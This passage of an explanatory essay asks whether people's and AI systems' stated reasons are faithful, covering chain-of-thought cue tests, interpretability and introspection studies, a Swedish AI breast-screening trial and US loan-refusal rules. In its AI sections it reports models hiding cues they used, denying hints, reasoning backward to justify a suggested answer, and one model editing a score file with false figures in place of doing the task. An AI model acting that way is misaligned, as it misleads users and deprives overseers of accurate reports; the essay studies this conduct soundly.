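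Most of these rates describe the chain of thought, which the applicant may never see. Young used a keyword search and found the cue in about 87.5% of chains of thought but 28.6% of final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. But he had asked multiple-choice questions and told the models to select exactly one answer, so their replies didn't need to give reasons. Somebody should repeat the comparison with a prompt that asks for reasons.

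Chains of thought are not always easier to monitor in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, has a chain of thought that is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Omissions and falsehoods

An explanation that leaves out a cue is incomplete, but it may not be false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue. Suppose the regional manager's note prompts the model to reread the CV, and the model recommends rejection because it finds the eighteen-month gap. An explanation that cites the gap names a real cause. But if the model would have recommended an interview without the note, the explanation still leaves out something important to the applicant. The cue test counts the explanation as unfaithful, which seems right for her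 purposes.

Mentioning a cue doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tries to make models acknowledge cues more often by altering their internal activity, but warns that more acknowledgement may not mean more faithfulness. A model might only be paying more attention to that cue, or describing an influence that played no part. If the haulage company trained its model to mention every note from a manager, the model's explanations would do well on a cue test that used such notes, but they might be no more likely to mention an applicant's postcode.

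Some explanations are plainly false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning models denied that a question contained any hints while using them in their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful explanations in ordinary questions too, partly by comparing a model's answers to a question and its reverse. The company could ask whether applicant A is better qualified than applicant B, and in a separate conversation whether B is better qualified than A. If the model answers "yes" both times and gives different reasons each time, something other than those reasons probably influenced its answers. Reasoning models did better in that study but were still not entirely faithful.

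In another test, which Young describes, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them, and checked whether the answers changed. If reversing a step doesn't change a model's answer, the answer didn't depend on that step. The results varied a great deal from task to task.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Planted cues reveal one cause at a time. To see how a model reaches an answer without them, researchers have to trace its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic.

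The units in a network usually have several unrelated functions, so the researchers built a substitute network that imitates the original but uses 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. For a given question, they drew a diagram of which features activated which others to produce the answer. Since the diagram describes the substitute, they checked it by suppressing features in the original model and seeing whether the answer changed as predicted.

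When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the total at about 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

That reply justifies the answer well, because anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is correct, but it is false as an explanation of how the model got there. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which is not how it learned to add. Its reply resembles the guesses of Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, who hadn't read the applicant's file but knew what usually makes an applicant seem intelligent. There is also no single correct account that every language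 model could learn to give. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and propose that these models add by a method resembling the movement of clock hands.

A false account of a correct sum harms nobody, but the same research included a more worrying example, in which the model could not do the calculation. The researchers asked it to work out the cosine of 23423 and multiply the result by 5, and told it that a person had done the sum by hand and got 4. The model's working gave the cosine as 0.8, which does give 4 when multiplied by 5. But the diagram indicated that the model had started from 4 and divided by 5 to get the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different total, the working changed to match. A hiring model whose input shows which applicant the regional manager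 prefers could likewise write an assessment to justify that choice.

The tracing also turned up explanations that named something that had helped produce the answer. In one medical example, the model read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs. It suggested asking whether her vision was disturbed, and explained that she might have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before it answered, although the question never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of another condition it had been considering.

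These findings don't establish how often models explain their answers faithfully. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, chose their examples from those successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The addition example shows that a model can describe a method it did not use, but it is unknown how often that happens in hiring.

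### Models that report their own preferences

Newell and Shanks argued that researchers in some experiments had asked people about the wrong thing or asked too late. The cue test may be unfair to models in a similar way, because it records only what they mention unprompted, not what they could report if asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) directly questioned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

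The researchers first gave the models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options. The decision-maker always takes the option with the higher score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅, where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value for that feature. Using only two features for simplicity, suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A flat with values of 0.9 for light and 0.5 for area scores 72 − 20 = 52. One with values of 0.4 and 0.2 scores 32 − 8 = 24, so he takes the first. They trained the models on 50 such choices for each decision-maker but never showed the models the weights.

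The models then made new choices, from which the researchers calculated the weight each model actually gave each feature. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing each feature. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the calculated ones.

| Source of the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
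|---|---|---|
| The original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is a control. The original models did not do well, which suggests that common sense about flats is not enough to guess the weights. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. This training also helped with preferences that nobody had instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

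Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with the best human result they know of, a correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in 2025 with a similar method. Reports with a correlation of 0.80 account for 64% of the variation in the actual weights, compared with about 56% at 0.75 and 29% at 0.54. The models therefore come close to the best human result only after practice. The stockbrokers in the 1972 study had a correlation of 0.34, though in a very different task.

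A model can give accurate reports without introspection, and Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that introspection produces them. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the model to describe his preference for light as well as to choose according to it. If the report is right, the applicant has no reason to care how the model produced it. But this possibility limits what anyone can infer about other cases. A weight is a standing preference, which a model can learn to describe. The regional manager's note affects only one decision, and a model that reports its general preferences perfectly might still fail to mention it.

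### Planting a thought

To test whether a model can report a passing internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore inserted a known one. He recorded a model's internal activity as it read "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for the same request about other words, which left a pattern that represents dust. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during a new conversation, in which he explained that he might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one.

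When Lindsey injected the pattern at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. It was one of the two best performers. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models, including Opus 4.1, claimed to detect one.

Lindsey ruled out several less interesting explanations:

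- The model might have read its own words and noticed that it kept mentioning dust. He therefore counted only replies that reported a thought before naming it.
- The injection might have made the model more inclined to say yes to anything. But it did not increase the number of yeses to unrelated questions whose answer was no.
- The model might have claimed to detect a thought because that gave it an opening to talk about dust. When Lindsey let it talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

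The model failed four times in five, and some of the failures were odd. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept. An applicant's question about a rejection would be more like this second test, because neither she nor the model would know what to look for.

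Other researchers have confirmed part of the result. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports moderate success with no false alarms, and traces the ability mostly to the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large models that anyone can download. The models often detected that something was wrong but misidentified it, and tended to name common, concrete things such as apples. The haulage company's manager could make the same mistake if he feels uneasy about a CV and settles on the first likely reason. Training may help. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model that learned to report injected concepts and could then identify some, such as "volcano", that it had not been trained on.

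Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the swapped photographs that exposed choice blindness in people. He inserted the word "bread" where it made no sense in a conversation, as if Claude had said it, and asked Claude about it. Claude called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into Claude's activity before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended. It was apparently comparing the word with a trace of what it had been about to say. This suggests that a model's account of its own words sometimes depends on more than how plausible they look. It does not show that Claude is better than the people who missed the swaps, because a stray "bread" is much easier to spot than a similar face.

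### The part of its working that a model can report

If a model can report some of its internal states but not how it adds, it would be useful to know which states it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, looks for the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, even if they don't match the word it is about to produce. The method measures how a small change in h, the network's activity at one layer, would change its final layer, and averages the effect over 1,000 texts and all later positions in them. This produces a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Multiplying h by J and converting the product into a score for each word, as the network's last step does, gives a list of the words that the activity tends to lead to.

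Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments that test whether patterns of activity inside Claude, each linked to a word, affect what it reports. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, "soccer" was at the top of the list of active patterns. When they replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. They also asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared on the list although nobody had mentioned it, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The patterns that Claude reports can therefore also produce its answers, as a faithful explanation requires.

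According to Anthropic, the patterns Claude can report on hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of its internal activity. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the pattern for Spanish with the one for French. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude wrongly said French, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

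This suggests how a hiring model might fail to explain its decisions. If it reasons step by step that an eighteen-month employment gap is a bad sign, it may be able to report the gap. If training on years of past decisions has made it write less warmly about applicants with gaps automatically, just as it writes Spanish without using the pattern for Spanish, it may have nothing to report. Nobody has yet tested this on hiring models. The method is also approximate, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that fit into a single token, so it might find "gap" but could not find "eighteen months without a job".

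A word on the list also needs interpreting. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared on the list as the model wrote the false figures. This would give an auditor a useful lead, but the auditor would still have to check it. If "gap" appeared while the hiring model processed the applicant's CV, the gap might have counted against her, or the model might have represented it without using it in the recommendation. To find out which, the company would have to suppress the pattern for "gap" and see whether the recommendation changed.

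### What the applicant gains

People and language models can both give false reasons without intending to deceive. The manager who cites team leadership and the model that claims to have carried the 1 each give an accepted account of how such things are done. It is hard to say which does so more often, because the cue test has no exact human equivalent. A researcher can ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue added, and the model will not remember the first time, whereas a person would. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups of people, so there is no human figure to compare with Claude's 25%.

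The applicant benefits from this difference even if the model's explanations are poor, because she can ask the company to rerun the model on her CV without the regional manager's note. If the model recommended rejecting her in 160 of 200 runs with the note and in 90 of 200 without it, the note raised her risk of rejection from 45% to 80%. This comparison is a kind of faithful explanation that doesn't rely on anything the model wrote about itself.

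However, the company has to know what to remove. If her CV and the instructions contain 40 details, it could change any one of them or any of 780 pairs, and the deciding factor may be something nobody thinks of as a detail, such as the order of the sections. The model's own explanation can suggest what to test, even if it is incomplete. The company must also have kept the instructions, the notes and the same version of the model. If it rents the model from a developer who has since updated it, a rerun tests a different model.

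A developer can trace the internal workings of its own models, and Anthropic has released code that lets others apply the newer method to models with public weights. A haulage company that rents a closed model cannot inspect it this way. Even with access, the company would need specialists, who might produce an understandable diagram for one rejected applicant in four. At present, a language model can give every applicant a fluent reason within seconds, and the company can test a few of those reasons by experiment, but it can't guarantee to any applicant that the reason in the letter decided the case.

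## A cancer-screening system beside a doctor

Checking a language model's stated reasons one applicant at a time is slow, and it can't show that the next reason will be true. In medicine, researchers can also decide whether to rely on an opaque tool by trying it on many patients and counting the outcomes. Swedish researchers did this for breast screening in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. The software they tested marks suspicious areas on an image without indicating what is suspicious about them.

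### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI support worked as follows, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*:

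- The software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10.
- One radiologist read the images if the score was 9 or lower, and two read them if it was 10.
- The software added a warning to the 1% or so of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
- From a score of 8 upwards, the software also circled suspicious areas. Radiologists had instructions to read the images first and turn the circles on at the end.

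The software described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* is a convolutional neural network. This type of network slides small grids of weights across an image, so it can detect the same pattern wherever it occurs. Radiologists made all the final decisions.

| Result | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
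| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found after a clear result | 82 | 93 |

In the trial, radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Because a method can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, the trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

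That is a 12% lower rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it narrowly passed.

Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). Randomisation should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain some of the difference. Radiologists may also have caught some cancers years before they would have caused symptoms, which is the purpose of screening, and others that might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Finding either kind raises the percentage caught.

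Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early cancers, which is reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### One woman's result

These figures give a hospital a good reason to use AI support, even if nobody understands why the system gives the scores it does, but they don't explain any particular woman's result.

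Hernström and colleagues show a mammogram in which the software circled a small mass with spiky edges, which turned out to be a 5 mm cancer. The circle shows where the software found something suspicious, but not what made it suspicious. A radiologist can point to the spiky edges, which are an excellent reason to recall the woman. The software may have responded to the edges too, or to something else in the same place.

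Suppose a woman gets a clear result after a score of 4 and finds a lump a year later. The hospital can tell her why only one radiologist read her images, because the rule is simple, but it can't tell her why the software gave them a 4. Under double reading, though, it probably couldn't have told her why two radiologists both missed the cancer.

The scores also influenced the radiologists, as the researchers intended. They hoped that low scores would make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and high scores would make them less likely to overlook a cancer. A radiologist who says she recalled a woman because of a small dense area may therefore be leaving out part of the cause, like the language models that didn't mention the professor's opinion. The trial cannot show whether the score helped in any one case, or separate the effects of the scores, the circles and the second readings.

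The trial also does not show how the software would perform alone. The software gave its strongest warning for 655 examinations, but radiologists recalled the woman in only 38.9% of them, overruling it in about 400 cases. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that Gommers said the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

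### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on things it cannot explain. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) quotes his claim that the opacity of machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades and still aren't certain why it works. In London's view, what matters is careful evidence that a treatment helps.

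Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other breast operations, because they believed that removing as much as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. London therefore objects to giving up accuracy for explanation where medical knowledge is patchy. He would approve an AI system for a specific task after a trial against ordinary care, much as regulators approve a drug for a specific illness. The MASAI trial comes close to what he asked for.

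The comparison with drugs works less well when the system moves to another hospital. Patients may respond differently to aspirin, but the tablet has the same ingredients everywhere, whereas the software's results depend on both the patient and the machine that took the image. MASAI used one make of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an AI radiology company in Bengaluru, says in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* that image quality in India varies dramatically between a leading city hospital and a rural one. He thinks a system would need testing on the equipment that Indian hospitals have.

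Such differences can matter a great deal. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it. They found that when one patient developed sepsis and another didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A trial can also miss differences between patients in the same country. In the Swedish trial, Hernström and colleagues did not record ethnicity, so they can't say whether AI support worked equally well for every ethnic group. They found fewer lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, with AI support (31) than without (40). The difference may be due to chance. They considered whether the software tends to give these cancers low scores, but an earlier study did not support that idea.

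Software also changes faster than drugs do. MASAI tested version 1.7.0, and almost five years passed between the first woman's screening and the publication of the final results. If the manufacturer has since released a new version, a hospital has to choose between the version in the trial and one the trial did not test.

### The patients with asthma

A well-known pneumonia model, which Adams also discusses, shows how a system can pass a test that doesn't measure whether it is fit for use. It learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The records were correct, but doctors had sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would discharge patients who needed intensive care.

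More testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the model's prediction was accurate for patients who got the usual treatment. London argues that the model was good at one task and the hospital would be using it for another, so the hospital should test it on the intended task. This is right, but the obvious test would be to let the model decide real admissions, and some patients with asthma might die before the results came in. A doctor who could read the model's rule would notice the mistake at once.

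Adams adds that the asthma rule is the easy case, since anyone who knows about lungs can spot it and engineers can correct it. The model could contain other mistakes that nobody has noticed. He thinks someone who uses it knowing this is acting irresponsibly, even if no patient is harmed.

The danger was smaller in MASAI because the software supported a task that radiologists already did, and they could see the images and overrule it. The trial also measured what the hospitals wanted to know, how many cancers they would find and how many they would miss. The case for relying on results alone is strongest when researchers can test the system safely on the real task and learn the right answer fairly soon.

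### The explanations doctors actually give

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel proposed in 2022 to measure the explainability of medical AI against the explanations physicians actually give. People often compare AI instead with an ideal doctor who can justify every step of a diagnosis. Zerilli and colleagues made the general argument about officials, and the 2022 proposal applies it to medicine.

By this measure, the screening software does rather well. Its score and circles give more detail than a radiologist's final decision in the trial, which was either that there was no suspicion of cancer or that the woman should come back. But a radiologist can say more when someone asks. For difficult cases, she could call a meeting where two radiologists looked at the images again and decided together, which they did about 2,000 times in each group. A colleague there can ask what she sees in the upper left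 corner and disagree with her answer. The comparison should include what doctors can explain when it matters, as well as what they usually write down.

Adams thinks human decisions are easier to explain than this comparison suggests. He defends a proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues to add a principle of "explicability" to the four usual principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and treating people justly. Doctors need to understand an AI system well enough to tell whether it meets those four principles, and somebody has to be accountable when it doesn't.

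Critics can object that doctors are opaque too, so the principle either condemns much of ordinary medicine or applies a double standard to machines. Adams replies that the explanation of a doctor's decision doesn't have to come from the doctor. He builds on Peters's point that experts absorb the reasons behind their training, and argues that other people can find those reasons in the profession's norms even if the doctor has forgotten them. He sees no reason to prefer an explanation we are given to one we find ourselves.

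The screening figures offer some support for this. Radiologists using double reading recalled 1.9% of women in the Swedish trial but 6.2% in a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Spanish women were aged 50 to 69 and the Swedish group included younger women. But Swedish programmes are known for recalling few women, and a Swedish radiologist who decides not to recall a woman with a doubtful shadow may be following that custom, whether or not she mentions it.

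A norm of this kind explains why Swedish radiologists recall fewer women in general, but the woman with the lump wants to know why one of them missed her tumour when a colleague with the same training might have seen it. Norms can also be mistaken. The theory behind radical mastectomy explained well why surgeons removed so much tissue, but it did not justify the operation.

Software has a social background too, since people chose its training images and decided that a score of 10 should lead to a second reading. Adams accepts this but, following Peters, denies that this background gives a system's outputs the reasoned basis that an expert's training can provide. That seems right for the score itself, but anyone can ask the people who chose the rule about second readings why they chose it.

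### Holm on shared decisions

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions on when a doctor may use the output of an opaque system. On the Validation View, the system need only have passed the kind of tests that regulators require of drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor must also have an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced this output. The views conflict over systems like the one in MASAI, which have done well in trials but can't explain their scores.

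Holm defends the Explanation View against two criticisms. The first is that explanations leave a gap for the doctor to fill. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the model, has the same limitation as the circles in MASAI. The doctor will probably assume that the model noticed whatever she notices herself. Holm suggests adding a description in words. The second criticism, often made of tools such as LIME, is that these explanations only approximate the model and may be false. Holm answers that science uses approximations all the time. The ideal gas law treats molecules as having no size, yet helps people understand how real gases behave.

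Holm recognises that the comparison with gases sets a high standard. Physicists have tested the gas law and know roughly when it fails, but a doctor who sees a heat map usually does not know when it is likely to be wrong. Holm regards finding this out as a task for researchers and thinks it is too early to assume that they will fail.

Holm's main argument concerns decisions that doctors and patients should make together. He takes an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an AI system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and that the system is usually right, but not why it recommended this treatment over the others. Holm thinks this leaves her without information she needs for an informed choice. He allows that a doctor may sometimes rely on a well-tested system without an explanation, so his conclusion applies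 only to shared decisions.

Suppose the system predicts that 91% of women like this patient will survive for ten years if surgeons remove both breasts, and 90% if they remove one. A system that ranks treatments by survival alone would put removing both first, but she may well prefer to have only one removed, and she can decide this without knowing the network's weights. The doctor needs to know what the system is designed to achieve, what it predicts for each option and how good the evidence is. Holm himself says that a prediction can't settle what to do, because the decision also depends on what the patient values.

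An explanation of the system's prediction about the patient would still be useful if the prediction rested on a mistake. If it showed her that the system had relied on a family history of breast cancer that someone entered in the wrong file, she could correct the error, which no trial result could reveal.

Shared decisions therefore need more explanation than screening does. A recall leads to further tests, which soon show whether there is a cancer. An operation is permanent, and the right choice depends partly on the patient. A hospital could reasonably use an unexplained score to decide who reads a mammogram but refuse an unexplained recommendation for surgery.

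### Whether explanations help doctors notice mistakes

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI systems more accurate together and help doctors justify decisions they made with AI. An explanation might also warn a doctor that the system has gone wrong, as when one showed that a classifier was relying on the snow behind the wolves.

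In an experiment published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of hospital patients with breathing failure, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map. The researchers also used models with deliberate faults, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were 80 or older. The faulty models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference could be due to chance, so the heat maps gave little or no protection against the faulty models.

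More recent research suggests that neither training physicians nor letting them question the model easily solves the problem. Sánchez reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained in how AI works. In another trial, physicians who could consult the language model GPT-4 about written cases scored 76%, against 74% for those who could not, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access to GPT-4 could ask for its reasons, but access made no reliable difference to their scores. Sánchez notes that he found no other randomised trial of this kind, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

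A doctor also needs her own skill to judge whether an explanation makes sense. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something other than AI use may have caused the fall.

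The MASAI researchers tried to preserve the radiologists' own judgement by having them read each mammogram before turning on the circles. Sánchez similarly recommends that doctors form their own view first and treat the system's output as one more piece of evidence. A hospital could go further and hide the risk score until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. If she then changed her mind, the record would show that the software had influenced her, even if nobody could say what the software had detected.

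## A refused loan: the reasons lenders owe

A woman whose bank has refused her a loan wants to know what counted against her and what she can do about it. Good results over many cases are less help to her than to a hospital, where they can justify using a system that nobody can explain. In the United States, a lender owes reasons for every refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision, while in the European Union the main duties to explain apply only to automated decisions.

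### The American rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a federal law against discrimination in lending. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), a lender that rejects an applicant must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. Regulation B, which sets out the details, gives the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to do this.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is in charge of the regulation, publishes official comments on it. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose its principal reasons, but disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The explanation must also be faithful, with reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

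The reason a lender gives for refusing a loan does not have to justify the refusal. If a scoring system marks people down for the age of their car, the lender must give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's rule that it is not enough for the lender to cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

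The notice can still be very short. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the length was too short.

### One refusal in numbers

Suppose the bank scores applicants on five factors and lends to anyone with at least 120 points. The woman gets 110. The table shows how the bank awards points, what she got, and the average points for applicants who only just passed and for all applicants.

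| Factor | Points | Her record | Her points | Just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | None 60, one 40, more 10 | One | 40 | 44 | 53 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Below 30% 50, below 60% 35, below 80% 20, otherwise 5 | 70% | 20 | 29 | 38 |
| Time at address | Below 1 year 5, below 5 years 15, otherwise 25 | 8 months | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Time in job | Below 1 year 10, below 5 years 20, otherwise 30 | 3 years | 20 | 17 | 21 |
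| Recent credit applications | Up to one 25, two or three 15, more 5 | One | 25 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | | | 110 | 122 | 146 |

The CFPB's comments describe two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons. The bank can compare her with the applicants who narrowly passed, in which case she is furthest behind on time at address (11 points), followed by credit in use (9) and late payments (4). Or it can compare her with all applicants, in which case she is furthest behind on credit in use (18 points), followed by late payments (13) and time at address (11).

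If the bank gives only two reasons, the first comparison produces "length of residence" and "proportion of credit in use", while the second replaces length of residence with late payments. Both lists are accurate, and the bank may use either method or another that produces substantially similar results. The principal reasons therefore depend on whom the bank compares her with, and the bank doesn't have to tell her which comparison it used.

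She may care more about what would have changed the result. She was 10 points short, and any one of these differences would have been enough:

- If she had lived at her address for a year, she would have had 120 points.
- If she had been in her job for five years, she would also have had 120.
- If she had been using less than 60% of her credit limit, she would have had 125.
- If she had made no late payments, she would have had 130.

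Measured in points, the smallest change is a longer time at her address or in her job, but another change may be easier for her. If she owes $3,500 on a $5,000 credit limit, she can get below 60% of the limit by paying off just over $500, whereas she would have to wait four months to reach a year at her address.

Principal reasons and counterfactuals (statements of what would have changed the result) correspond roughly to the input-influence and sensitivity styles that Binns and colleagues described for insurance. They give the applicant different information. When the bank compares her with people who just passed, time in her job is not among her principal reasons, because she has more points for it than they do on average. But two more years in the job would still have got her the loan.

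A counterfactual can mislead her if the bank gives her only one. Suppose the bank tells her that she needed four more months at her address. She waits, but meanwhile her debt grows to 80% of her limit. She gains 10 points for the address and loses 15 for the debt, and the bank refuses her again with a score of 105. The bank should have told her that everything else had to stay the same.

Even the shortest list of reasons can help her find a mistake. If she has lived at her address for eight years but a clerk typed "eight months", seeing "length of residence" on the list gives her a reason to check. With the correct figure she would have 130 points.

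### What a loan officer's notice can leave out

If a loan officer reads the same application without a score and refuses it, Regulation B requires his reasons to relate to the factors in the applicant's record that he actually reviewed. His notice could read exactly like the bank's, listing "length of residence" and "proportion of credit in use".

However, he has no points to support it. He may tell her that he would have approved the loan if she had lived at her address for a year, but he is guessing how he would have decided. The studies of stockbrokers and doctors suggest that he may be wrong about how much weight he gives each factor.

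He may also have disliked her accent, or compared her with the very wealthy applicant he had just seen. If he knew that either affected his decision and left it out, the notice would not accurately describe what he considered. If he didn't know, he could not have listed it. An examiner who has the bank's points table can recalculate her score and see whether the stated reasons are true. To check the officer's reasons, the examiner would need many of his decisions, and even then could only find a pattern.

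American law thus requires the same explanation whether a loan officer or a credit score decides, but an applicant has better grounds to trust the explanation that comes from the score. This is a good reason to keep records of how officers decide. The officer's reasons still have some value, since he may well report an obvious factor correctly, and having to name his reasons may discourage him from refusing people on a whim.

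Many lenders combine scores with human judgement, and the comments cover this too. Suppose the bank refuses anyone below 105 points, accepts anyone with 120 or more, and leaves the rest to the officer. The woman's 110 points put her in the middle group. If the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from both the score and his assessment. If her score had passed but the officer had refused her anyway, as the bank's procedure allowed, the reasons would have to come only from what he reviewed, even if the score had included the same factors.

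### Models without a points table

Both methods in the CFPB's comments assume that each factor has its own score. A neural network may not work this way, because the effect of one factor can depend on another.

Suppose a model deducts 10 points from applicants who have both moved recently and used much of their available credit, but deducts nothing for either factor alone. The woman is refused because of this deduction. Changing either factor would restore all 10 points, so a method that changes one factor at a time attributes 10 points to each, or 20 in total, although she lost only 10. Another method might attribute 5 points to each. The bank should give both factors as reasons, but in a model with hundreds of factors, the choice of method could determine which four appear in the notice.

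The CFPB said in a June 2022 circular that lenders who use complex algorithms, including AI, still have to meet the notice requirements, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. On the same day it withdrew a circular on the proper use of its sample refusal forms, listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

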